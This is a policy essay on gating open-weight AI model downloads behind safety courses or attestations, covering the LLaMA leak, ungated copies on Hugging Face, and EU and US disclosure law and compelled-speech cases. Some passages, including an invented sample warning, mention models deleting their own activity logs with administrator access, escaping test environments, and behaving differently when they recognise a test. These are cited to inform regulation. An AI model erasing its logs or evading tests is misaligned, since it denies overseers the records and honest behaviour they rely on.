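The participants were online survey takers playing for small sums, and they had the chance to cheat soon after making the promise, so the study doesn't show whether a promise made at download would last.

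Ofcom, the regulator that enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, said in its 2025 guidance that asking users to state their own age does not count as highly effective age assurance, and neither do contract terms that forbid children to use a service. Sites that need such assurance have to use a stronger method, such as matching a user's face to photo identification.

The oath study and Ofcom's position are compatible, because a declaration can make a large group somewhat more honest on average and still be useless for establishing whether a particular user is 15. A host that wants to keep dangerous people away from a model likewise has to check individual users, so it needs verified access. A promise might be of some benefit if the host only wants ordinary users to be a little more careful.

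### Making a promise matter after the download

Most of the successful warnings concerned an act people were about to commit, and many threatened a real penalty. A download gate comes too long before the dangerous act, which may not even be illegal. In most places, for example, it is not a crime for an engineer to give an agent an administrator password. The only consequences that can truthfully be listed at the gate are a suspended account, a possible lawsuit and a record that could count against the user after an accident.

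Exaggerating these consequences would probably backfire, because developers talk to one another and would soon learn that nothing happened to anyone who broke the rules.

Hosts could detect some breaches, because although much of what people do with a model is private, some people publish their code or upload adapted versions. Each month, a host could check a random sample of public projects against what their owners had promised, suspend accounts for serious breaches and publish the totals. This would be the closest equivalent to having an administrator logged in. The checks would cover only people who publish their work, and might persuade some of them to stop publishing.

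Verifying identity matters mainly because it gives people something to lose. Someone who makes a promise from a throwaway email address can break it without consequence, but a promise from a verified company address that names the person responsible for the deployment could come up in a lawsuit or an insurance claim. Checking a company address is also much quicker than PhysioNet's review of references.

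The wording should be specific enough that a user would know when they were breaking it. For the agent in the specimen gate, the attestation could read:

> I am responsible for how Example Logistics uses this model. We will not give it administrator access to any system unless it runs in a sandbox and keeps logs it cannot change. I understand that the host may check our public projects and suspend our account.

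The host could show several versions of the promise to randomly chosen users and compare how many of their public projects complied with it. Agent software could also repeat the promise on the screen where users set permissions.

Deterrence could help a gate prevent noticeably more harm. In the pessimistic case of the earlier formula, education prevented 12 units of harm, while people who passed the gate knowing the risk caused 300. If an attestation prevented 5 percent of those 300 units, it would avert another 15, more than the education did.

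The 5 percent figure is invented, and the effect would vary widely. It might be higher for companies with cautious lawyers, but it would be close to zero for someone who wants an agent to escape human control, because that person has already accepted far worse consequences than a suspended account.

*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes a 2022 case in which Hugging Face hosted a model trained on millions of posts from an extremist message board. The YouTuber who trained it had used it to post there more than 30,000 times. Hugging Face's chief executive first suggested that the model could stay online if its author added more disclaimers and made it harder for non-experts to use, but staff then decided to block access completely. Blocking was probably the better choice for a model whose most likely misuse is deliberate, because a longer disclaimer would have made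 little difference to the people most eager to download it.

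## Whether a gate can hold when copies circulate, and what it costs

A course, warning or promise can affect only the people who come across it, and many people get a model from somewhere other than its developer's page. A gate also requires time and personal information from people who would never have caused harm. Developers have run gates for several years, so there is some evidence on both problems, including a case in which a gate failed within about a week.

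### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, the first of its Llama models. To prevent misuse, the company said it would grant access case by case to academics, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories, under a licence for non-commercial research (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023). This form of verified access was stricter than requiring a safety course.

A week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, using BitTorrent, which lets people download files from one another without a central host. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, users promptly put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face too. Meta sent takedown requests and Hugging Face complied, but no company hosted the BitTorrent copies, so Meta had no one to ask to remove them. Nellis reported in *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims* that Meta said some people had "tried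 to circumvent the approval process" but that it would keep the same release strategy.

Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had failed to remove a unique identifier that Meta had put in the files to trace leaks. Even if Meta could identify the person, it could not get the model back. In a letter (U.S. Senate, 2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley argued that Meta should have known the model would spread. They asked how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered letting them use the model in a sandbox instead.

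The approval process also seems to have restrained the wrong people. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, turned LLaMA into a chatbot that people prompted to produce hate speech, and he said his download was legitimate. Meanwhile, Stanford researchers who had adapted LLaMA to follow instructions held back their weights while they discussed the matter with Meta.

The LLaMA leak is weaker evidence against an education requirement than it might appear. Meta was trying to keep the model away from most people, so a single leak defeated the purpose, as happened with the encryption programs of the 1990s. Most people who wanted LLaMA also had no other way to get it, whereas someone who could get the official files after a five-minute course would have much less reason to look for a torrent.

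### Copies on the same host

Leaks account for a minority of copies today. Many users prefer versions that repackagers have converted to run on ordinary computers or with particular software. Longpre and colleagues found that in the year to August 2025, three repackagers (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for over 22 percent of Hugging Face downloads of models less than a year old.

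At least four of the ten most downloaded models in that period were converted copies, judging by their names. One, a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.2, accounted for 1.0 percent of downloads. No model from Meta's own pages was in the top ten.

The 22 percent figure does not mean that a fifth of users are getting around gates, because most models have no gate and comfy mainly serves people who generate images and video, which have little to do with loss of control. There seems to be no published count of ungated copies of gated models, but the available figures suggest that adapted versions rarely keep the gate. A scan posted on Hugging Face in May 2025 found gates on 17,126 of 1,723,818 models, or about 1 percent. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) reports more than 100,000 variants of the company's Gemma models. The figures come from different years, but even if every gated model in the scan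 had been a Gemma variant, most of the variants would have had no gate.

Some copies are also more dangerous than the original. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people have fine-tuned many open-weight models to disable safeguards or perform harmful tasks. A gate on the original alone would therefore require a course for the safer version but not for the more dangerous ones.

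If a model's licence is permissive, making an ungated copy is easy and usually legal. In *Disable "gated access", it is Apache 2*, the Hugging Face user kno10 asked a developer to remove the gate from an openly licensed model. The user pointed out that anyone could upload an ungated copy, admitted to considering it, and added that this would spoil the developer's download statistics. The user evidently meant no harm and just found the gate annoying.

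One solution is to extend the gate to copies. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (2025), a paper about AI that imitates a person's writing style, urges Hugging Face and other hosts to apply a model's access controls to its copies and to models derived from it. It suggests automated checks for similar weights, and giving every download slightly different weights so that a host could trace an unauthorised copy to its source. As the LLaMA leak showed, tracing is more useful for assigning blame than for containing a leak.

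Model pages on Hugging Face can carry a tag naming the model they derive from. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) used these tags to track how people adapt the leading language models. A host could automatically put the original's gate on any page that names a gated model as its base. It could also run similarity checks to look for copies uploaded without the tag.

The host would also have to decide when a model derived from another counts as new. Longpre and colleagues found that 7 percent of downloads were of models that people had adapted at least twice. If someone turns a powerful agent into a small program that sorts invoices, requiring a course on cloud permissions would make little sense. A reasonable rule might cover all straightforward conversions, plus any adapted version that can still act as an agent. A few groups make many of the popular conversions, so getting their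 cooperation first could achieve a lot.

### A coverage example

Suppose that 1,000 people get a new agentic model, 400 from the original page and 600 from copies. A gate on the original would reach 400 people, while one that travelled with the copies would reach all 1,000 if every copy were on the same host. In practice, some copies will be elsewhere, so the table assumes that 150 people get the model from another host, a colleague or a torrent.

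| Where people get the model | Users | Gate on the original only | Gate on every copy on the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original page | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Copies on the same host | 450 | 0 | 450 |
| Copies elsewhere | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total who meet the gate** | **1,000** | **400** | **850** |

If the host failed to recognise copies that serve a fifth of the 450, the 850 would fall to 760.

Some people will also change their behaviour to avoid the gate. If only the original had a gate and a quarter of the 400 switched to an ungated copy, 300 would still meet the gate. If every copy on the host had a gate, people would have to leave the host to avoid it. If 5 percent left, about 808 would remain.

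This greatly changes the earlier estimate of harm averted. The optimistic case put the reduction at 6.7 percent by assuming that users who pass the gate cause 80 percent of the harm. If harm is instead spread evenly among users, a gate that reaches 300 of them would avert only about 2.5 percent, while one that reaches 808 would avert about 6.8 percent. All of these numbers are invented, but in this example, making the gate apply to copies does more good than raising the share of users who learn and remember the lesson from 30 to 70 percent.

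Even 808 may be too high, because many people who use a model never download it. *Import Gated Models*, a guide from the cloud company Exoscale, tells customers to supply an access token from someone who can read the gated files. The service then runs the model from its own stored copy, so the customer's colleagues can use it without going through the gate.

Some people use open-weight models through online services rather than downloading them. In Lambert and Brand's data, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75 percent of downloads. The largest open models, which are more likely to be capable agents, need expensive hardware, so many people probably rent access to them. A download gate might miss a large share of the users it was designed for, though the company running such a service can monitor the model and switch it off.

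### Hosts and developers in other countries

Developers often release a model in several places at once. The Decoder reported that Gemma 4 was available on Hugging Face, on Kaggle and through Ollama, a program that downloads and runs models. If only one of these had a voluntary gate, users could easily bypass it without meaning to. All three are probably subject to US law, so a legal requirement could at least apply to them equally.

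A requirement that applied only to American developers would miss much of what people now use. Longpre and colleagues found that Chinese models received 17.1 percent of recent downloads and American ones 15.8 percent. Most of the rest went to models from individual users and international online groups. Lambert and Brand looked only at about 1,500 prominent language models and found a much wider gap, with 1.15 billion cumulative downloads for Chinese models by March 2026 and 723 million for American ones. Both counts put China ahead, but the size of its lead is uncertain because Lambert and Brand's totals include repeated automated downloads, which Longpre and colleagues mostly removed.

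A requirement for hosts would work better, because many people download Chinese models from Hugging Face, an American company. But a Chinese developer could avoid the requirement by publishing only on ModelScope, Alibaba's host. Lambert and Brand acknowledge that their figures leave out ModelScope and other platforms, which may already carry meaningful traffic.

How likely this is depends on how much the gate demands. A developer that wants users around the world would give up a lot by leaving Hugging Face, and a five-minute course does not seem like enough reason to do so, but it might leave if every American user had to wait a week for approval. Legislators could block foreign sites that ignored the rule, but this would be a drastic way to enforce a safety course, and it would not stop file sharing over BitTorrent. They would probably be wiser to accept the gap in enforcement.

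### What legitimate users pay

The course would take most people a few minutes. If a million people each spent five minutes on it, the total would be about 83,000 hours, or 46 years of full-time work at 1,800 hours a year. That time might be well spent if it prevented one serious accident with an agent, but it would be wasted for a model that can only label photographs.

Gating is much harder on the people a developer turns away. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, a researcher posting as hallowheart described being refused one of Meta's image models. The researcher, who listed an affiliation with the Harbin Institute of Technology in China, wanted the model for academic robotics research and asked what further information Meta needed. Hugging Face does not let rejected users apply again, so a public request was one of the few options left. Refusals like this come from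 manual approval, though, and a course that lets people correct their answers would not have to turn anyone away.

Gates can also break automated systems, even for people who have permission. In *Deploying Fine-tune LLama3*, a user with access to Meta's Llama 3 describes adapting it and then trying to run the result on a rented server. The server tried to fetch a file from Meta's gated page and got an "unauthorized" error, probably because it did not present the user's credentials. Exoscale's stored copies avoid repeated failures like this by letting later users skip the gate. Hosts may have to choose between reliable automation and showing the warning to everyone.

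The burden of gates grows with the number of models a person uses. *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (2025) examined 45 medical models and found that 22 had gates, so someone who wanted to compare them all would have to hand over personal details 22 times. The terms can also be confusing. Prov-GigaPath, a model for analysing tissue images, has an Apache licence, which permits commercial use, but its access form limits users to research, and a careful user would have to work out which applies.

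The contact details a gate collects go to the model's publisher, which may be a large company with a privacy department or an individual the user doesn't know. For an education requirement, the host could instead keep the records itself, give developers only totals, and send safety alerts on their behalf. Users would then not have to trust every developer whose model they tried.

The gate also burdens people with limited English, and a test burdens them more than a notice does. They can skim a notice or run it through a translator, but they may fail a test question because they misunderstood one word. The host would then record a vocabulary problem as a lack of safety knowledge. Comparing first answers across languages would help reveal badly translated questions.

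### Whether gates drive people to other models

Nobody appears to have measured how much a gate reduces downloads. Llama's history gives some indirect evidence, showing that a gate like Meta's does not prevent a model from becoming popular. Lambert and Brand found that Llama, which Meta gates, was the base for 44 percent of new adaptations in August 2024, and that its downloads reached an all-time lead in early 2025.

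Llama then lost its lead to Alibaba's Qwen models, which generally have no gate. Qwen passed Llama in cumulative downloads in September 2025, and by March 2026 it had 942 million to Llama's 476 million. Lambert and Brand give explanations other than the gate. Alibaba kept releasing models in many sizes, including small ones that people download in huge numbers, while Meta released few new models. The gate may have driven some users away from Llama, but we can't tell how many from these figures.

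Some developers are attaching fewer conditions to their models. When Google released Gemma 4, it replaced its earlier Gemma terms with the Apache licence, which has no use restrictions. If only one developer required a safety course, it might fear losing users to rivals. A host-wide rule would remove much of that fear, since rival models with similar abilities would have the same gate.

A developer could measure the effect fairly easily by turning its gate on and off in randomly chosen weeks and comparing downloads of the original model, its copies and similar models from competitors. If downloads of the original fell during gated weeks and downloads of the copies rose by the same amount, people would be avoiding the gate rather than giving up on the model.

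### Whether partial coverage reaches careless users

Proponents can reply that a gate does not have to reach everyone. People with something to hide will look for an ungated copy, but careless users have no particular reason to, so a gate that covers 40 percent of users might cover more than 40 percent of the careless ones.

Torrents and foreign hosts are less of a worry because an engineer who has never thought about loss of control is unlikely to search a message board for a leaked copy just to avoid a short lesson about it.

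It answers worries about repackagers less well, because people can miss a gate without trying to avoid it. Someone who installs a desktop program and picks a model from its menu may get a repackager's copy without ever visiting the developer's page. Hurried people are also the most likely to choose whichever version downloads immediately. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 users in the earlier example are careless, and only 25 of them use the original page. A gate there would reach 40 percent of all users but only 25 percent of the careless ones.

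The reply therefore works best when the gate covers every copy on the main hosts, because the easy way to get the model then goes through the gate. Even then, some people would get the model from a colleague or a cloud company. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the wide spread of open-weight models as inevitable and calls for building awareness of their risks and resilience to them. Doing so means teaching people who never see a download page.

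Developers could reach some people who get a model from a torrent or a company server by putting a short risk notice inside the model's files, in a standard format that programs could display when someone first runs the model. Anyone could delete the notice, but most repackagers would have no reason to. It could not make users answer questions, however.

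## What the law already requires people to be told, and what it could compel

A government would need a law to require safety education before people can use any copy of a model, and in the United States it would probably have to defend that law in court. Several laws already require companies to tell people about AI or other online risks, but nearly all of them let people ignore the message. The exception is a Minnesota law on social media, which the state has agreed not to enforce for now.

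| Law or bill | Who must tell whom | When | Must the person respond? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Companies must support AI literacy among their own staff | While they supply or use AI systems | No set test | In force, but weaker since July |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Model developers must inform companies that build on their models | When those companies plan to use the model | No | In force, with an open-source exemption |
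| China's interim measures on generative AI | Service providers must guide their users | No fixed moment | No | In effect since 2023 |
| New York A 3411 | Operators of generative AI would tell users that output may be inaccurate | While the user has the system open | No | Vetoed in November |
| Arizona HB 2311 | Chatbot operators would tell account holders that they are using AI | Constantly, or at the start of each session and every three hours | No | Would apply from September 30, 2027 |
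| Minnesota social-media law | Platforms must warn every user about mental health | On every visit | Yes, to continue | Enforcement on hold |
| Colorado social-media law | Platforms must inform users under 18 about health effects | Under one option, after an hour's use or late at night | No | Blocked by a federal judge |

### Training and documentation in the European Union

Of the laws in the table, only the European Union's AI Act pushes companies to train anyone. Article 4 originally required them to do their best to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI systems sensibly and recognise what could go wrong. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, requires companies only to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains.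 A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes this as an obligation of means, so a company has to make an effort but doesn't have to achieve a particular result.

The duty in Article 4 falls on companies that use AI systems as well as those that supply them. If Example Logistics, the invented firm in the specimen gate, were in France, it would have to do something to prepare the engineer who sets its agent's permissions, whether it had downloaded the model or rented a closed one. Article 4 therefore does not favour closed models as a download gate does. It also covers a colleague who takes the model from the company server and never sees the download page.

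But Article 4 requires very little. A short talk that never mentioned loss of control might satisfy it, and firms can get the model before giving the talk. It also does not cover people who use AI privately. A download course could still be useful to European firms, since a certificate would be some evidence that they had made an effort.

Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give companies that want to build on it enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations. An annex lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, architecture and licence. The list does not specifically include the results of tests on whether the model evades oversight. The company that receives the documentation does not have to read it before using the model.

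### Notices about AI systems

New York came close to requiring a much simpler warning. On March 9, 2026, its legislature passed A 3411, which Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026) describes as 30 lines long. The bill would have required the owner, licensee or operator of a generative AI system to display a clear notice on the user interface that output may be inaccurate.

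On November 20, New York Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings, even though it had passed almost unanimously. WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reports that she criticised its "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach". The warning would have appeared even on artistic systems whose output nobody expects to be factual, and she thought this might violate free-speech protections. Groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other companies had lobbied against the bill. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology and communications firms, asked for a veto in August, arguing that the bill lacked clear definitions. One of its sponsors, Clyde Vanel, hopes to agree a compromise with the governor next year.

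A 3411 would have fit open-weight models poorly, because weights have no user interface, so the duty to give users the notice would have fallen on whoever ran the model in a program. Troutman Pepper Locke thought the bill appeared to cover a company's internal tools too. The fine was $1,000 for each user who did not get the notice, so a firm that ran a downloaded model for 500 employees without one could have owed $500,000, while the developer who published the weights might have owed nothing.

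Arizona's *House Bill 2311* (2026), as amended by the Senate, would make chatbot operators tell account holders that they are using a conversational AI service. It excludes services designed and marketed mainly for developers or researchers, and a model's developer would not be liable when another company offers the model to the public and breaks the rules. These exclusions would leave out most people involved in a typical download of model weights.

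Many similar bills have failed. Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers five states, lists unsuccessful proposals in Illinois, Massachusetts and New York to make chatbots or search engines disclose that they use AI. It also lists a bill, vetoed by California's governor, that would have required companies offering tools to imitate a person's face or voice to warn consumers that unlawful use could lead to civil or criminal liability. This warning was closer to the deterrent messages on the decoy websites than to safety education, and a release requirement for models with obvious criminal uses could include a similar one.

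New York has enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It requires large developers to publish details of their safety protocols and report any incident to the state within 72 hours of identifying it, according to the New York Governor's Office's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. Someone writing a course could use this material, but the duties the governor's office describes do not include teaching users.

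Legislators may also be losing interest in notices. In October 2026, New York banned a dozen features of companion chatbots for users under 18, such as claiming to have emotions. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted in Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, said states were moving beyond basic disclosures to regulating how chatbots are designed and operated.

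China has the broadest duty to educate. Article 10 of its 2023 interim measures requires providers of generative AI services to guide users to understand the technology rationally and use it lawfully. The measures prescribe no course or test, so providers have a lot of freedom to decide what counts as guidance. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude organisations that develop the technology without offering it to that public. A developer that only publishes model weights might therefore have no duty to guide anyone.

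### Minnesota's compulsory acknowledgement

Minnesota's *Mental Health Warning Label* law (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2025) requires social media platforms to show a mental health warning every time a user arrives. The warning disappears only when the user leaves or "acknowledges the potential for harm" and chooses to continue, so people cannot use the platform without responding to it. It must include the details of a crisis helpline, and the platform cannot put it only in its terms and conditions or let users turn it off. The law covers adults as well as children.

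This requirement is more demanding than a download gate in one way, because many people would see the label several times a day, while a gate would normally appear once per model. Those people would soon get used to the label, though. The requirement is less demanding in other ways, because users do not have to show that they understood anything and the statute does not require platforms to record who clicked. Platforms may therefore have no list for sending later alerts and no evidence of what a particular user had seen.

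Minnesota changed the wording of its social media warning shortly before the law took effect. An early text in the *Minnesota Social Media Mental Health Warning Label Guidelines* warned that social media use "may negatively impact your mental health". On June 1, the Minnesota Department of Health (2026) replaced the earlier guidance with a single message. It opens with a statement that the State of Minnesota requires the message, then says "some studies have shown" a link between too much social media use and symptoms such as anxiety and depression. The new message looks easier to defend because it makes clear that the state is speaking and cites research instead of predicting effects on the reader.

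It did not satisfy NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, Snap and YouTube. In its lawsuit, NetChoice (2026) objects that the state can change the label at any time without public comment. It also objects that platforms cannot add information if the state considers it extraneous and it makes the warning less prominent. According to FOX 9's *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked*, NetChoice's Zach Lilly said there was no scientific consensus on how social media affects mental health. Minnesota argues that the label is commercial speech that gives people accurate information.

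The law took effect on July 1, but the attorney general's office agreed not to enforce it unless the judge ruled against the companies. The judge appears not to have ruled by early December. Lawmakers drafting a safety education requirement could avoid some of these complaints by publishing the required text for comment and letting developers add their own explanation next to it.

### How American courts review compelled speech

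The First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies. Hugging Face could put a course on every model tomorrow without raising a constitutional question. A law requiring it to do so would be different, because courts generally treat compelling someone to speak as seriously as preventing them from speaking. How strictly a court reviews the law depends on what it compels:

| Compelled speech | Usual standard | What the government must show |
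|---|---|---|
| Factual, uncontroversial information in commercial speech | Zauderer | The requirement reasonably serves a legitimate aim and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome |
| Other commercial speech | Intermediate scrutiny | It directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| Non-commercial speech | Strict scrutiny | It serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means |

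The choice of standard often decides the case. States would much rather defend a disclosure law under Zauderer, and few laws survive strict scrutiny.

In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to discipline a lawyer for leaving a fact out of his newspaper advert. The advert told potential clients that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but not that they might still have to pay the costs of the case. The Court reasoned that an advertiser has only a minimal constitutional interest in withholding accurate facts about what he is offering.

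A more recent New York law fits the test well. Companies that use personal data to set an individual price must tell the customer that an algorithm did so. The notice states one fact about the price while the customer is deciding whether to pay it. A federal district court upheld the requirement, though Troutman Pepper Locke reported in March that the ruling was on appeal.

The Supreme Court limited Zauderer in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (NIFLA, 2018). California had required licensed clinics for pregnant women, many of which opposed abortion, to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court found that Zauderer did not apply because the notice was about the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial topic.

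California had also required unlicensed centres to disclose that they had no medical licence. That requirement failed too, even though it covered a plain fact about the centres themselves. The Court thought the state had shown only a hypothetical problem, and the rules would have put a long notice, in several languages, into even a very short advert. The majority said it was not questioning health and safety warnings that courts had long accepted, or purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

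A download gate would probably do better than the licensed clinics' notice, as long as it describes the model the user is about to download. The unlicensed centres are a more worrying comparison, because no AI system has caused a loss of control in the full sense and an opponent could call that danger hypothetical. A legislature would be wise to rely on actual events, such as the escapes from test environments in 2026 and the tens of thousands of exposed OpenClaw agents, and to keep the gate short.

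### Warnings in Texas and Colorado

A 2023 Texas law required pornographic websites to check visitors' ages and display health warnings, including claims that pornography is potentially addictive and is proven to harm brain development. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the age checks but blocked the warnings. The Supreme Court upheld the age checks in 2025 under intermediate scrutiny. The warnings were not part of that appeal, so the Fifth Circuit's decision against them stood.

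The Fifth Circuit considered the warnings commercial speech, comparing the sites' landing pages to the entrance to a strip club, where the business is commercial but has an element of speech. The warnings still failed because of their content. Under the court's test, a statement is uncontroversial only if nobody disputes its truth in good faith on scientific or evidential grounds and it is not an integral part of a live political or moral debate.

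Colorado's law was milder and failed at an earlier stage. It required large social media platforms to give users under 18 research-backed information about how social media affects the developing brain and young people's health. A platform could either design its own way of doing this or show a notice when a minor had used it for an hour in a day or was using it between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., repeating the notice at least every half hour. Fines could reach $20,000 per violation, and each affected user counted as a separate violation.

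Judge William Martínez of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado blocked the requirement before it took effect, in his *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (November 6, 2025). He concluded that the notices were probably not commercial speech, because they were not advertisements, they concerned social media in general rather than a particular product, and platforms had no economic motive to show them. He also thought that platforms express themselves by choosing what to put in people's feeds, which made them more like newspapers than like the pornographic websites in the Texas case. He therefore applied strict scrutiny. *Colorado’s Mandatory Social Media “Warning Labels” Are Unconstitutional* (Goldman, 2025) also explains that the mandate did not qualify for the more lenient Zauderer review.

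Colorado argued that platforms were free to choose their own words, but the judge found that they still had to deliver the state's message that heavy use might be risky. He accepted that protecting children's health was a compelling interest, but found that Colorado could pursue it less restrictively by informing young people itself or offering platforms incentives to show the notices.

Some of this reasoning would count against almost any warning, since a company rarely has an economic motive to tell customers that its product is dangerous, and a warning on a ladder isn't an advertisement. If higher courts gave these points much weight, they would have to explain why ordinary product warnings are acceptable. The stronger point is that Colorado's notices were about social media in general. A general lecture on the dangers of AI would have the same problem, but a gate that reports findings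 about one model would avoid it.

Hosts could also claim that they express themselves by ranking and recommending models. That claim would be easier to defend for the Hugging Face home page than for a file a user has already chosen.

Masnick and Gellis, in *netchoice*, object that the Supreme Court's decision on the Texas age checks effectively overturned earlier cases and that such checks are spreading to other websites. They report that in June 2026 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, ruled for Ohio over its law restricting minors' use of social media. That ruling weakens one of the authorities the Colorado judge used, a lower court's decision against the Ohio law.

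The Colorado case is before the Tenth Circuit. In May, 43 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reverse the order, arguing that the law would survive even strict scrutiny (Curley, *States, DC Urge 10th Circ. To OK Colo. Social Media Law*, 2026). Colorado says the required notices are factual and research-based (MediaPost, *Colorado Battles Tech Group Over Media Warnings*, 2026). The Center for Democracy & Technology and other groups told the court that the message was "neither factual nor uncontroversial" (MediaPost, *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law*, 2026).

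Similar disputes have begun in California and New York. NetChoice challenged California's social-media warnings in October (Grande, *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*, 2026). It challenged New York's on November 13, citing the Colorado injunction (Burg, *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*, 2026). Governor Hochul signed the New York measure in December 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *NY Gov. Hochul Signs Bill Requiring Social Media Warning Labels*, 2025), eleven months before she vetoed the AI accuracy notice partly on constitutional grounds. The appeals courts could considerably improve or worsen the prospects for compulsory warnings.

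### Two sample warnings

Suppose a state required hosts to show a risk statement before the download of a highly autonomous model. It is considering two texts, both invented:

> In the developer's October 2026 tests, this model deleted its own activity logs in 14 of 200 trials when it had administrator access.

> This model could escape human control and cause a global catastrophe.

The log warning has a good chance of counting as factual, because it describes the product the user is about to download and an outsider with the test records could check the number. The developer might still argue that the warning misleads people, because the test was artificial or because the word "deleted" suggests a motive. The state could reduce this risk by requiring the developer to publish its method and letting it add a sentence of context. The state could also specify the test in advance, so that the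 developer only has to report a result and not give an opinion about how dangerous its model is. Martínez cited a Ninth Circuit case in which California had improperly forced companies to give subjective opinions about harms to children.

Even an accurate number might not qualify for Zauderer, because the download might not be commercial. Meta gives Llama away but may benefit when other businesses build on it, so a court could reasonably treat its licence page as part of a commercial relationship. A university that publishes weights for other researchers, however, is not selling anything. If a court found that the warning was not commercial speech, the state would have to satisfy strict scrutiny even though the warning was true. A state could limit this problem by applying the law only to companies that make money from their models or from hosting, but careless users could then download a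 university's model without a warning.

The catastrophe warning would almost certainly fail the Zauderer test. Nobody can check the prediction, experts disagree in good faith about whether AI systems will ever be capable of causing a catastrophe, and the question is under active political debate. Preventing a catastrophe would surely be a compelling interest, but the government could publish the same warning on its own website, an option Martínez thought Colorado should have considered.

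Attributing the prediction to someone else probably wouldn't solve the problem. "Some experts believe that AI could cause human extinction" is true, but so was a cancer warning that the Ninth Circuit rejected in 2023. One version of that warning, which California wanted for the weedkiller glyphosate, said that an international agency had classified it as probably carcinogenic and that other regulators disagreed. The court still found the message too controversial to compel under Zauderer. The ruling also weakens the case for Minnesota's "some studies have shown", although a court could distinguish the two because the research on social media differs from the research on glyphosate.

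Some of the four statements in the specimen gate would be easier to defend in court than others. The statements that further training can weaken the safeguards and that the developer cannot recall a copy are factual and describe the model being downloaded. The statement about escapes from test environments is also factual, but it concerns other developers' models. A small developer could complain, as the clinics did in NIFLA, that the state was making it talk about someone else's activities. The legally safest compulsory text would leave out the escapes and give results for the model itself.

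This would push a release condition towards specific findings, which also seem to work better as warnings than general ones. But it leaves a gap where the risk is most serious. If a developer finds no log deletion in 200 trials, the compulsory text might contain nothing alarming, even if its own staff suspect that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The developer could disclose that suspicion voluntarily, but a state would find it hard to compel the disclosure.

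### Requiring an answer

A tested course would be harder to defend than a notice. It takes longer, so it is more likely to be unduly burdensome, and it requires the user to respond. Users in Minnesota would have to acknowledge a potential for harm that some may not believe in. Similarly, a user who thinks loss of control is science fiction might object to clicking "I understand that this model could escape human control".

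A course can avoid most of this by testing what users have read rather than what they believe. Even a sceptic can correctly answer "How many times did the model delete its logs in the developer's tests?" A question about the safest permissions is more open to argument, so the host should make clear that it is asking what the developer recommends.

A government could also write the course itself, as the FAA does for drone pilots. A state could run a short AI course on its own website and require hosts to check for a certificate before releasing the files. Hosts would not have to deliver the state's message, which would remove much of the compelled-speech problem. The Texas decisions partly support this approach, since they allowed the state to make websites check their visitors but not to make them display contested health claims.

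The Texas age checks survived because states may keep sexual material from children, and the Court thought the burden on adults was incidental. The comparison is limited because there is no similar group from whom a state may withhold model weights. If the weights are protected speech, requiring a certificate would put a condition on receiving speech. The Supreme Court struck down such a condition in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), which concerned a law that made people return a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

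Courts have not settled whether model weights are speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also said that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interests. Weights are harder for people to read than source code, and someone who downloads them usually wants to run the model. A state could therefore argue that it was regulating access to a powerful machine. Publishers of research models would have a better claim that they were communicating scientific results.

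Under any standard stricter than Zauderer, the state would need evidence that the gate works. Martínez pointed out that Colorado had offered no evidence that a message from the platforms would be more effective than the same message from the state. He also doubted that a small improvement would be enough. The earlier estimates of how much harm a gate would avert rest on invented numbers. A randomised trial comparing the host's course with a link to a government website would give a court much better evidence, and a legislature could run a voluntary trial before requiring anyone to take part.

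A government could do much to promote safety education without compelling anyone. It could write a good free course, offer to pay hosts to add it, or download models for its own staff only from hosts that require it. Hosts might refuse, but they would have few grounds to sue unless the government threatened to punish them for refusing.

### Open-source status in Europe

In the European Union, a developer might worry that a gate would disqualify its model from the AI Act's open-source exemption. The Act sets its own conditions for the exemption, which differ from the Open Source Definition discussed earlier. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.

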